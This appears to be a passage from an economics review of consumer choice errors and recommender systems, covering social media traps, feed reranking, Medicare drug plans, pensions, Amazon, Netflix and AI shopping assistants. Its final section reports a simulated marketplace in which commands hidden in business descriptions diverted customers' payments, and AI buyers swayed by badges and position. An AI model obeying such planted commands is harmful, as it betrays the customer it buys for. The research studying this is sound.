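In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked American college students to put a dollar value on deactivating their social media accounts, either alone or along with everyone else, and used real payments to encourage honest answers. According to a University of Chicago brief on the 2023 working paper, users wanted an average of $59 to deactivate TikTok and $47 to deactivate Instagram if others kept their accounts. But they would have paid $28 to have everyone, including themselves, deactivate TikTok, and $10 for Instagram.

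Economists usually measure a product's value to a user by the smallest payment that would persuade her to give it up. For the average TikTok user, that payment is $59. This is the difference between having TikTok and being without it while others still use it, so it doesn't show that users are better off than they would be if nobody used the app. In the table, the value of a world in which nobody uses TikTok is set at zero, and the values of the other two situations are calculated from the students' answers.

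| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the app | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including her | −$28 | −$10 |
| Everyone uses it except her | −$87 | −$57 |

The average user is $28 worse off with TikTok than she would be if nobody had the app, but she would be $87 worse off if others had it and she didn't. Joining is therefore sensible, since it improves her position by $59. If being without TikTok became more unpleasant, she would demand more money to leave, even though nobody would enjoy the app more. People without accounts would also pay for others to leave, on average $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram, according to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago.

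An app can be a trap only if other people's use of it makes life worse for those who stay away. Becoming more useful as more friends join isn't enough, since that is also true of the telephone. In a trap, the usual measure of consumer surplus is wrong even if every user judges the product correctly, knows her own tastes and has perfect self-control, because the measure takes everyone else's behaviour as given. More information or a screen-time limit won't get her out. A recommender that suits each user a little better could even deepen the trap by increasing what a user loses by being the only one who leaves.

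The exact amounts are uncertain. People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, as the students with the coffee mugs did, and this may have inflated the $59. That tendency can't explain why users would pay to be rid of the app, though some may have wanted to register their disapproval of social media. Students on one campus may also depend more on each other's apps than other adults do. Users also differed in whether they benefited. The 2023 paper classed 64 per cent of active TikTok users and 48 per cent of active Instagram users as worse off because the app exists, and *I'll pay money to get rid of social media* reports 60 and 46 per cent from the 2024 version. Many of the other users would lose if everyone had to leave.

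### Reranking feeds for civility or stated wishes

Better ranking is a less drastic remedy than abolition, and it might remove some of the harm while leaving the useful parts. The largest independent test began in September 2024. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. The 9,386 participants got either the normal feeds or one of five alternatives. Two promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of those two also demoted insults and outrage. The other three added news from reliable sources, replaced political posts with ones likely to interest supporters of both parties, or inserted posts that contradicted political stereotypes.

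Taken together, the alternative rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Participants spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X, so X's own ranking evidently didn't maximize the time these users spent there. They reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The alternatives had no detectable effect on their well-being or their knowledge of the news.

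Most of the decline in experience came from two of the alternative feeds, one that added news and one that challenged stereotypes. Both inserted posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow, which may have displaced posts they valued. The feed that promoted civil posts and demoted outrage reduced hostility between the parties without a significant decline in experience. Because these feeds were meant to benefit society, the small decline is not evidence against ranking by what users want. It does show that a feed can improve public life while making users' experience slightly worse.

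The effects might be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because writers would adapt to it and it would also reach phones, where the extension couldn't change feeds. But only 3,739 people answered the final survey, and three of the ten planned outcomes changed significantly. Meta's 2020 trials, which included a return to chronological feeds, found no effect on polarization.

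To rank a feed by users' own wishes, a platform must first find out what those wishes are. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) compared two ways of doing this. When the feed was based on an interview about what people wanted, 48 per cent preferred it to a baseline feed and 29 per cent preferred the baseline. When people filled in structured settings by hand, the split was 33 to 28 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the usual page of sliders and checkboxes may not produce a feed people prefer, even when they know what they want. The experiment didn't establish whether people who liked their new feed would still prefer it after a month, or would open it when they were tired.

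### Platforms' own tests of survey-based ranking

Platforms do not rely on engagement alone. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), YouTube was using predicted survey answers in its ranking by 2019, and Facebook had models to predict whether people would call a post "worth your time" by 2021. Since then, Meta and the Chinese video company Kuaishou have built survey answers more deeply into their short-video feeds and published the results of live tests.

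These systems have to learn from very few answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Kuaishou that asks, "Are you satisfied with this video?" The question appears on about 0.5 per cent of views, and viewers click on fewer than 2 per cent of those questions, which gives at most one answer for every 10,000 views. Kuaishou therefore trains a separate part of the system to predict the answers, and uses it to train the main ranking model to favour videos that people say satisfy them.

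Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar model, which predicts how well a video matches a person's interests. Of the videos that Meta's older rules classed as a match, users said 48 per cent matched their interests. The new model raised this to 63 per cent, so more than a third of its positive predictions were still wrong.

*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a third question at Meta: how likely people are to return to the platform for more posts like the one they have just seen. The table shows the results of the live tests next to those of the independent trial.

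| Trial | Effect on use | Effect on satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Stray and colleagues, six months | Facebook −22, Reddit −12, X +19 seconds a day | Experience index −0.038 standard deviations; no effect on well-being |
| Meta, interest question, over 10 million users | Total engagement +5.2% | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.8% |
| Bakhshi and colleagues, return question, 14 days | Sessions per user +0.03% | "Not interested" responses −2.6%, reported content −1.4% |
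| Li, He and colleagues, satisfaction question, 7 days, two parts of the app | Watch time +0.6% and +0.5% | "Satisfied" answers +0.9% and +0.5%, "dissatisfied" −0.7% and −1.1% |

In all three company tests, use and satisfaction rose together, so a platform can please its users more without losing business. But companies are more likely to launch, and to write about, changes that don't reduce use, so a ranking that made people happier but reduced their use might never have been published.

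The satisfaction figures also come from complaints about individual videos, or from the same kind of survey question whose answers the systems were trained to predict. People answer in the middle of a session, just after a video has held their attention. Someone may be satisfied with each of forty videos and still wish she had stopped after ten. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, her answers may come from the impulsive system 1.

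Some later work at short-video companies has dropped the survey from the evaluation. *SaFRO* (2026) reports a two-month test of "satisfaction-aware" ranking in Kuaishou's search results. People watched for longer, reworded their searches less often and were more likely to keep using the app, and this last effect grew over the 60 days. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) corrects for bias in satisfaction data and compares its method with several others, including the Kuaishou questionnaire system. Its "user satisfaction metrics" are retention, time in the app, views, likes, follows, shares and comments, so an app that people couldn't stop using would score very well.

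The choice of survey question can also reintroduce engagement. Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions by how well the answers predicted whether a person would return the next day. Without survey data, their model was right 78 per cent of the time. Adding the question about returning raised this to 83 per cent, while asking whether the video had been worth the person's time didn't improve accuracy. A company that picks its question by this test will discard the one closest to true value and keep one that a compulsive user could answer with "very likely". Bakhshi and colleagues caution that next-day results and a 14-day trial don't establish longer-run value to users.

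It would be better to ask people how long they had wanted to stay, as Kleinberg and his co-authors proposed. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song compared ideal with actual screen time using ordinary surveys and a phone app. A platform already records actual time, so it would only have to ask users for their ideal time, but none of these company tests lists ideal time among the outcomes.

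## Estimates from purchase records: insurance, pensions and marketplaces

Purchase records cover far more people than any experiment, and often bigger decisions, but they don't show what buyers believed or whether they were satisfied afterwards. Economists look for buyers' mistakes in these records by taking a rule that any well-informed buyer would follow, whatever her tastes, and measuring how far real choices depart from it.

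### A dollar of premium and a dollar of drug costs

Medicare's private drug plans suit this method well. Members pay a fixed premium plus part of the price of each drug they buy (their out-of-pocket cost). An extra dollar of premium should therefore deter them from choosing a plan as much as an extra dollar of expected out-of-pocket cost.

Suppose one plan has a $300 premium and would leave a buyer with $700 of drug costs, while another has a $400 premium and would leave her with $500. The second is $100 cheaper overall. But if she gives drug costs only a fifth of the weight she gives the premium, the plans seem to cost $440 and $500, so she picks the first.

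Abaluck and Gruber (2011), in *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, used the pharmacy records of 477,393 people who had a Medicare Part D drug plan in 2006, the programme's first year. They calculated what each person would have paid under every plan available locally, assuming the same drug use. In their preferred estimates, premiums influenced people's choices more than five times as much as out-of-pocket costs did. Only 12 per cent of people had the cheapest plan, and the average person could have cut their total spending by 31 per cent.

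Abaluck and Gruber found that the typical member could have saved 23 per cent by choosing a plan no riskier than the one they had. It can be sensible to pay more for protection against a bad year, but that doesn't explain this extra spending.

They also tested whether people valued a plan's features beyond the money those features saved. The standard plan had a gap, the "donut hole", in which it paid nothing until a member's drug spending for the year reached $5,100. People behaved as though full cover for the gap was worth over $300 more than it saved them, although it reduced out-of-pocket costs by only about $100 on average. They seemed to choose plans that looked good in general without working out what the plans would do for them.

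In the terms of the theoretical models, these people misperceive one attribute of the plan, its full price. The insurer states the premium, but a buyer can find her out-of-pocket costs only by looking up each of her drugs. Abaluck and Gruber estimated that people would have been better off by 27 per cent of their total costs if they had been fully informed and chosen rationally.

One objection is that members know things about their health that researchers can't see. If a researcher's forecast of someone's drug costs is poor, she may appear to ignore those costs when she is responding to a better forecast of her own. Abaluck and Gruber allowed for this in a smaller sample. Premiums had about seven times the influence of out-of-pocket costs before the correction and about four and a half times after it, so private knowledge explains part of the gap, but most of it remains.

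### Mistakes or unmeasured tastes?

The method works only if the researcher has measured everything that buyers care about. A plan that looks too expensive may have a better helpline or include a nearby pharmacy. Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers (2016) raised this objection in a comment that shares the original article's title, *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*. They reported that 79 per cent of decisions from 2006 to 2010 were consistent with basic axioms of consumer theory. A decision counted as consistent if some coherent set of tastes could explain it, such as a strong preference for one insurer's brand.

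In their reply, *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, Abaluck and Gruber (2016) objected that this test can hardly detect a mistake. A buyer with an extreme taste for quality could rationally choose a plan that costs thousands of dollars more than another but has a very slightly higher quality rating. The more features the researcher adds, the fewer plans are worse than another in every respect. Ketcham and his co-authors had also calculated that a typical member needed to value her plan's brand at only $47 for her choice to make sense. Abaluck and Gruber replied that $47 would justify choosing her plan over one particular alternative, but not over every other available plan.

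They also conceded that, in better data, people with high drug spending were more likely to buy cover for the gap than people with low spending. Their original article had found no such difference. Even so, only 22 per cent of the people who would have saved money with this cover had it, and the rest missed an average saving of $590.

Both sides found that people gave premiums much more weight than out-of-pocket costs. They disagreed about how much money people lost through the resulting choices. Estimates of that loss depend on how the analyst treats the part of each choice that the measured features don't explain. The table gives the estimated loss as a share of members' total costs.

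| Estimates by | Unexplained part left out of welfare | Unexplained part counted as real taste |
|---|---|---|
| Ketcham and colleagues | 28–39% | 7–9% |
| Abaluck and Gruber, 2016 | about 20%, or $272 a person | about 16% |

Keane, Ketcham and colleagues, in *Evaluating Consumers' Choices of Medicare Part D Plans*, later tried to divide the unexplained part into tastes and errors, and concluded that the average loss was small. A statistical model can make this division only by making assumptions about people's tastes. The records show that people overspend, but not how much of the overspending is a mistake. A survey of why members chose their plans might help more than another model of the same records.

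### Three remedies and who would lose from them

In an early version of their study, Abaluck and Gruber estimated that limiting the menu to the three plans with the lowest average cost would probably have made members better off. They were more cautious in the published article, where they wrote that removing plans at random wouldn't help and that officials might be unable to tell which plans to keep.

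Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers (2016), in *Estimating the Heterogeneous Welfare Effects of Choice Architecture*, compared a shorter menu with two other remedies. They linked insurance records to a national survey that tested members' knowledge. They counted a choice as informed if the person making it knew that drug costs vary between plans and sensible preferences could explain the plan chosen. About 58 per cent of choices met both conditions. They assumed that the remaining members really had the same tastes as informed people of similar age, income, education and health. This approach applies Bernheim and Rangel's proposal to discard choices made under a misunderstanding.

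The first remedy was a 2014 government proposal to limit each insurer to two plans per region, which would have cut the average menu from 47 plans to 31. The second was a letter like the one in the Wisconsin trial, naming each member's cheapest plan. The third moved members into the plan that would have been cheapest for them given their previous year's drugs, unless they opted out.

The results depend on why people stay in their old plans. Informed members behaved as if moving to another insurer would cost them about $1,300, and uninformed members as if it would cost about $3,000. As with pension defaults, the records can't show how much of this is real inconvenience and how much is error. Ketcham and colleagues therefore simulated each remedy under optimistic and pessimistic assumptions. In the optimistic case, reluctance to switch is entirely error and the remedy makes uninformed members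 choose like informed ones. In the pessimistic case, at least part of the reluctance reflects real inconvenience or tastes, and uninformed members don't learn to choose better.

| Remedy | Assumptions | Gain | Lose | Average change per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two plans per insurer | Optimistic | 23% | 77% | +$6 |
| | Pessimistic | 1% | 99% | −$107 |
| Personal letter | Optimistic | 81% | 19% | +$103 |
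| | Pessimistic | 48% | 12% | +$28 |
| Cheap default, free to opt out | Optimistic | 81% | 9% | +$89 |
| | Pessimistic | 83% | under 1% | +$50 |

The shorter menu does worst because no plan is bad for everyone. In the optimistic case, it benefits uninformed members by an average of $75 and costs informed ones $37. These figures assume that each insurer would keep its most popular plans. If insurers could keep their most profitable plans instead, the average loss in the pessimistic case would double to $219.

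But many of the 77 per cent who lose from the shorter menu lose very little. Only 17 per cent would have had their own plan abolished. In this type of model, every extra plan has some chance of suiting a person for reasons the researcher can't see, so removing one makes almost everybody slightly worse off on paper. Ketcham and colleagues counted anyone who lost more than a cent as a loser. An analyst who treated more of the unexplained part of choices as error would estimate less harm from the cut. Ketcham and colleagues' data do give a separate reason to doubt that long menus were the problem, since members with more plans to choose from were no more likely to make uninformed choices.

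The letter harms some people because it relies on last year's prescriptions. If a member falls seriously ill, the recommended plan may cover her new drugs badly. The default has the same weakness, and its benefit also depends on how easily people can opt out. The gain would disappear if opting out cost members an average of $135 in time and trouble in the optimistic case, or $65 in the pessimistic case.

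All three simulations hold premiums fixed. This is a serious limitation because insurers have a reason to change their prices when a remedy moves many people into cheaper plans.

### When better choices raise other people's premiums

In health insurance, adverse selection occurs when the people who expect the highest bills choose the most generous plan, which raises its premium and puts off healthier people. *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (Handel, 2013) showed that helping people choose better can make this problem worse.

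Suppose 100 employees are in a generous plan. Half are healthy, with expected claims of $2,000 a year, and the other half have expected claims of $8,000, so a premium that covers average costs is $5,000. Thirty of the healthy employees would be better off in a basic plan but have never got round to switching. If a reminder prompts them to leave, the average cost of the remaining members rises to about $6,290, and the premium rises by nearly $1,300. Some of the 20 healthy employees who stayed may then leave too, which would raise the premium again.

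Before the reminder, inertia had kept healthy and sick employees in the same plan, which held the premium down. The higher premiums that the sick now pay are partly a transfer, since the people who left pay less. The overall loss comes from employees who leave the generous plan because its premium reflects other members' medical bills, even though they value its cover at more than it would cost to insure them.

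Handel studied a large American employer that changed its health plans and made everyone choose again. In later years, employees who did nothing stayed in the same plan, even as premiums changed considerably. For some employees, one plan became worse than another whatever their medical bills, yet only about a tenth of those already in it left within a year. On average, employees behaved as if switching cost them about $2,000.

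Handel then simulated a policy that removed three-quarters of this inertia. Employees gained when premiums were held fixed, but lost on average when premiums adjusted to the costs of each plan's members. With that adjustment, the welfare loss from adverse selection roughly doubled.

This result doesn't necessarily apply to Medicare. Ketcham and colleagues note that premiums in Handel's simulation adjust only after people have chosen, whereas real insurers set premiums in advance using forecasts of who will join. They also cite three studies of Medicare drug plans that found instead that less inertia or inattention would benefit members, mainly through lower premiums. Competing insurers can raise prices for customers who never compare plans, and would lose that power if customers did. Insurers didn't compete in this way at the employer Handel studied. Whether a reminder helps overall therefore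 depends on whether the benefit of holding down prices outweighs the harm from healthy and sick people sorting into different plans.

### Misinformation that looks like a taste for safety

Handel and Jonathan Kolstad examined a different employer in *Health Insurance for "Humans"* (2015). Its employees could choose between a generous plan and one with a high deductible, the amount a member must pay before the insurance contributes. Many chose the generous plan even though the high-deductible plan would probably have left them with more money. An economist who looked only at the records would conclude that these employees strongly disliked risk.

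Handel and Kolstad surveyed employees about the plans and linked their answers to the plans they had chosen. Some believed that the generous plan gave them access to more doctors, although both plans covered the same ones. Others knew little about the savings account that came with the high-deductible plan, or overestimated the time it would take to manage. These employees were more likely to choose the generous plan. Once Handel and Kolstad accounted for what employees knew, the employees appeared much less averse to risk.

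Removing the generous plan would take valuable protection from employees who choose it because they fear large bills. It would do much less harm to those who choose it because they are wrong about which doctors each plan covers, and a correct list of doctors might have been enough to change their minds.

Misinformation can also make people look more willing to take risks than they are. In the Medicare data, the uninformed members' choices implied that they enjoyed risk, while informed members were about as cautious as buyers of other insurance. When Ketcham and colleagues combined the two groups, members appeared not to care about risk. A recommender that inferred tastes from these pooled choices would recommend plans with too little protection, which no group of informed members wanted.

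### Two pension menus that were cut

Simulations of shorter menus depend on assumptions about taste, so cuts to actual menus are useful evidence. In *Simplifying Choices in Defined Contribution Retirement Plan Design* (2018), Donald Keim and Olivia Mitchell studied a large American employer that removed nearly half of the investment funds from its workplace pension. Employees who had held the deleted funds ended up in funds with lower fees and less frequent trading. Keim and Mitchell estimated that these employees would save over $9,400 each over 20 years. Their portfolios also held fewer shares and carried less risk than those of colleagues whose funds were kept.

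The lower fees fit the model in which people misjudge products, since small annual percentages are easy to overlook and each expensive fund on a menu is another chance to do so. The fall in risk is harder to judge because it helps employees who had taken more risk than they realised but harms those who had wanted more shares and the higher returns they might bring. When funds closed, the money in them also had to be moved, and employees who did nothing didn't choose where it went. Some of the effect may therefore come from the funds that received the money rather than from the number of funds left.

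Since 2000, Swedish workers have put 2.5 per cent of their pensionable income into individual accounts, known as the premium pension. Henrik Cronqvist and Richard Thaler described the scheme's launch in a 2004 paper. Savers could choose from 456 funds, and the government encouraged them to pick their own rather than stay in the default fund. About two-thirds did. They paid average fees of 0.77 per cent a year, compared with 0.17 per cent for the default, and put nearly half of their money into Swedish shares. The most popular fund after the default invested heavily in technology companies. It had gained more than 500 per cent in the five years before the launch and lost about 70 per cent in the three years after.

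Over those three years, the default lost 30 per cent and the average chosen portfolio lost 40 per cent. A single stock-market crash is weak evidence about which funds were better, but the difference in fees is reliable evidence. Over 30 years, an extra 0.6 per cent a year in fees reduces the value of a lump sum by about a sixth.

The market later grew to more than 800 funds, some of which turned out to be fraudulent. The government first tightened the entry rules, which removed several hundred funds. In 2022 it set up an agency to procure the rest. The agency invites fund managers to compete within each category, such as global index funds, and admits the funds it judges best on cost and quality.

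Removing dominated funds from a menu is designed to help people who misjudge products. If eight funds track the same index, the cheapest dominates the other seven, so removing those seven takes away nothing an informed saver would want. This approach is also more careful than the two-plan limit proposed for Medicare, because that proposal didn't specify how officials would choose which plans to keep.

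Procurement does less for savers who misjudge their own tastes. A saver may understand every fact about a fund but wrongly think she can stand large losses, then sell in a panic when they come. In Mikhalishchev's model, she needs more similar options rather than fewer options. A fund that mixes shares and bonds would suit her better than a choice between an all-share fund and an all-bond fund. Many Swedes don't use the menu. Within about a decade of the launch, nearly all new savers were staying in the default fund. For them, that fund's fees and level of risk matter more than anything the agency procures. The procured menu is too new to judge by pension outcomes.

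### How Amazon ranks its own brands

Amazon competes with the sellers it ranks, a conflict of interest that a pension agency with no funds of its own to sell doesn't have. In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023), Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Alexander MacKay recruited shoppers to install a browser extension that recorded their search results. They then compared the positions of Amazon's own brands with those of products with similar prices, ratings and other visible features. Amazon's brands ranked higher, and their advantage over comparable products was 30 to 60 per cent as large as that of sponsored products, whose sellers pay for their position.

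Like the Medicare estimates, this comparison could be wrong if it leaves out features that matter to customers. For example, Amazon may know from its records that customers return its own batteries less often. Ranking them higher for that reason would help shoppers but look like favouritism. Amazon may instead promote its brands because it earns more from them. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from search positions alone.

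In a later field experiment, *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, Farronato and her co-authors used a browser extension to hide Amazon's brands from some shoppers. Those shoppers mostly bought comparable products instead and didn't search noticeably harder. If a brand has close substitutes, moving it up the page can't do much harm to shoppers who buy it, though it can still take sales from sellers listed below it. The experiment couldn't show what would happen if Amazon hid its brands from everyone and other sellers changed their prices.

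### What personalisation adds at Netflix

Netflix subscribers pay a flat fee, so researchers can't use prices to estimate what a title is worth to a viewer. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how recommendations affect what people watch. The researchers, most of them Netflix employees, fitted a model to the viewing of two million American users, who could choose from about 7,000 titles. They checked it against an experiment that made some kinds of title more prominent, and the model predicted fairly well which titles viewers would switch to.

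They then simulated older and simpler recommenders. Engagement, measured as the chance that a user watches something on a given day, would fall by 4 per cent with the type of algorithm Netflix used about ten years earlier. It would fall by 12 per cent if everyone saw the most popular titles, and by 16 per cent if the recommendations were random.

People who see a title recommended are much more likely to watch it than an average user who doesn't. Zielnicki and colleagues attribute 51 per cent of this difference to the recommender picking people who were already more likely to watch the title, 7 per cent to the effect a recommendation would have on anybody, and 42 per cent to picking people who respond unusually strongly to it. Titles of middling popularity benefited most from this last effect. Almost everyone who would like a hit already finds it, and very obscure titles have too small an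 audience to target well.

A viewer may respond strongly to a recommendation because she would love the series and had never heard of it, or because its picture and title are hard for her to resist late at night. The model adds the same kind of bonus to a recommended title in both cases, so Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about how much recommendations benefit viewers.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that measured real changes rather than simulated ones. For 60 days in early 2025, Netflix kept updating the recommender for some of the 8.5 million subscribers in the test and left it unchanged for the rest. The updates raised viewing hours by 0.37 per cent and the number of different titles people played by 1.2 per cent. People also gave 0.57 per cent more positive ratings and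 watched 1.3 per cent more titles for at least half an hour (or to the end, if shorter).

The average play, however, became slightly less likely to last half an hour or earn a positive rating. Aridor and colleagues think this may be because the updates led people to try extra titles that they liked less than their usual choices. When they tried to allow for these extra plays, they couldn't tell whether titles suited viewers better or worse than before. They consider the average title comparable in quality.

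Neither Netflix study measured whether the extra viewing was worth more to people than what they would otherwise have done, so the engagement gains don't establish welfare gains. Netflix treats engagement as a sign that subscribers will stay. Staying is better evidence of value than engagement because subscribers pay every month, but it is not proof, since people also keep paying for gyms they hardly visit.

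## Tests of AI assistants that recommend and buy

Unlike a Netflix subscriber, who can scroll past the first row of titles, someone who asks an AI assistant for a cordless drill usually gets a handful of brand names and can't see which drills the assistant left out. But she can tell the assistant things that a search box can't use, such as that she has never owned a drill and doesn't know what matters in one.

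*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites an estimate that 23 per cent of American consumers made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), 40 people shopped with Amazon's assistant, Rufus, and rated their satisfaction with the items they chose at 4.5 out of 5 on average. Some complained that they saw fewer options at a time than in an ordinary search.

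Most tests of assistants involve no human shoppers. Researchers either examine the assistant's output or have a language model play the customer. Such tests can show what an assistant recommends, but not whether a person would be better off taking the advice.

### Which brands reach the list

In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (September 2026), Malthouse, Lee and colleagues call language models "emergent choice architects" because the models put together a menu that no shopkeeper or category manager has chosen. The researchers tested six models: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked each model 40 times for up to five brands in each of five categories, such as hiking jackets and cat food.

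All 240 lists of cordless drill brands, each limited to five names, contained DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi, and only the order varied. Craftsman and Black+Decker never appeared, and neither did L.L.Bean or Eddie Bauer in the lists for hiking jackets. The models favoured expensive brands over mass-market ones in both categories, but not in every category. A brand's Google search volume predicted its prominence better than its advertising budget did.

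The models recommended different brands when the request described a person. Malthouse and his co-authors wrote 20 requests for drills, including one from somebody who watches tutorials and builds things at weekends but isn't a professional. Craftsman, which sells mainly to such people, appeared in 35 per cent of lists. L.L.Bean appeared in only 5 per cent of lists for similarly detailed jacket requests, including one from a teacher who wanted something tough, affordable and practical for school trips. When the requests used phrases from the brands' marketing, Craftsman appeared in 81 per cent of lists and L.L.Bean in 89 per cent. So the models had information about both brands but seldom used it when requests were in an ordinary shopper's words.

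Leaving out a brand harms a shopper only if that brand would have suited her better than the ones listed, and the study didn't measure whether it would have. A list of five well-regarded drills may be good for someone who can't tell a sound drill from a bad one, but it is worse for someone who hangs two shelves a year and would be happy with a cheaper tool. The researchers also switched off web search, so an assistant that looks up current products might produce different lists.

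### Helping a buyer who doesn't know what she wants

People can describe their needs to an assistant only if they know what those needs are. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, give the example of a novice hiker buying boots. She can state her budget if the assistant asks, but she may need to see some boots before she knows which style she likes. She can't say how deep the treads should be until someone explains how tread depth affects grip on different ground.

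Saracay and her co-authors first checked this account with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. Each person got questions about ten features and could respond by asking for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for one or the other at least once. People stated a preference in 85 per cent of cases after seeing examples and in 75 per cent after an explanation.

They then tested five assistants on simulated shoppers. Each shopper was based on a real person's purchases or ratings, and a language model wrote its messages. The shopper began with only a few preferences and gained others when the assistant asked the right question, showed an example or explained a feature. After up to five turns, the assistant recommended five items. It succeeded if the shopper picked the item the real person had bought or rated highly.

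Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94 per cent of the time when it received all the shopper's preferences at the start, but only 28 per cent of the time when it had to draw them out in conversation. The best conversational result in any category was 56 per cent, by GPT-5.2 on clothing. The assistants typically asked six to ten questions, but none of the five volunteered explanations of technical features. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of example products with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36 to 46 per cent. Assistants could therefore be more helpful just by describing the products they show more fully.

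These simulated shoppers lack some preferences but are never wrong about the ones they have. The test doesn't include a person who is sure she wants a heavy leather boot but would hate wearing it. The scoring also relies on revealed preference, treating the item someone actually bought or rated highly as the right answer. The people in the sweater study may have formed their preferences from the explanation, as the insurance customers may have done when they saw a score. Their ability to answer therefore doesn't prove that they had discovered what they would enjoy.

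An assistant that helps people work out what they want can influence the answer by choosing which questions to ask. If it never brings up tread depth, for example, a shopper who hasn't heard of it won't notice the omission. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) studies this risk, but only in a synthetic test without human shoppers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) argues that such influence matters more than open product placement because people can't discount what they don't notice, but it calls the existing evidence fragmentary.

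### When the assistant does the buying

Some assistants can also choose products and pay for them. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shopping site and tested AI buyers on it. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and badges, then estimated how each change affected the AI's chance of buying it. The table shows the effects on a product that the AI would otherwise choose 10 per cent of the time.

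| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a "sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Add an "overall pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Raise the rating by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

All three models preferred cheaper and better-rated products, as a sensible shopper would. But for Claude Sonnet 4, the badge increased a product's chance of being chosen as much as cutting its price by nearly half. A seller whose product moved from the second row to the first could roughly double its price without losing sales from Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but could raise it by only 17 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the AI to ignore position made little difference. Adding an instruction to put price first made it more sensitive to price and reduced the badge's effect.

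Following a badge can be reasonable, since a real retailer might award it to products that customers seldom return. Allouah and his co-authors assigned badges at random, so the badges in their shop were unrelated to quality. Paying double for a product because of its position on the page is harder to defend.

Sellers can also tailor product descriptions to AI buyers. In the same shop, a second AI rewrote one product's description without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on which AI was buying. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but one mousepad gained 22 points when GPT-4.1 was the buyer.

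These models date from 2025 and companies have since replaced them. A later poster by the same team reports that badges, prices and ratings affect newer models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview) in the same directions, and that position effects still differ between models. Other work from 2026 suggests that position often matters less than it did in this shop. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), models on average recommended the fifth hotel on a list only 3.7 percentage points less often than the first, although the first hotel had an advantage of about 26 points with Gemini 2.0 Flash. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found position effects mainly when the AI used less reasoning effort. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), people showed a stronger position bias than AI agents did. An assistant with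 some position bias may therefore still choose better than a person who would have taken the first result.

### More options, worse purchases

A real market also has sellers who answer questions and make offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulated such a market, in which AI assistants bought meals or building work from AI-run businesses. Each simulated customer wanted particular items and amenities. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

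In the scoring, an order that normally cost $20 was worth $40 to a customer if she got everything she wanted, so she gained $20 at the usual price. If the restaurant lacked the outdoor seating she had asked for, the meal was worth nothing to her and she lost $20.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gains when the search tool returned the three most suitable businesses. With ordinary search results, longer lists made customers worse off. Going from three results to 100 cut total gains by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

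This looks like the harm from long menus in Sheshinski's model, but the cause may be different. Bansal and colleagues think that longer lists led assistants to start conversations with unsuitable businesses, whose offers then arrived early. All the models strongly favoured the first offer, accepting it between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes never waited for a second. If they are right about the cause, it might be enough to make the assistant collect several offers before it accepts one, without shortening the list.

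The models also differed in how easily a dishonest business could manipulate them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by fake awards, invented reviews or commands hidden in a restaurant's description. With GPT-4o and two small open models, hidden commands often diverted all the payments to the dishonest business.

The size of these losses depends on the scoring, which treats a meal as worthless if the restaurant lacks a patio the customer wanted. The simulation also gives every assistant a correct statement of what its customer wants, so no customer misjudges her own tastes. A real customer might ask for live music and then regret it because she can't hear her friends.

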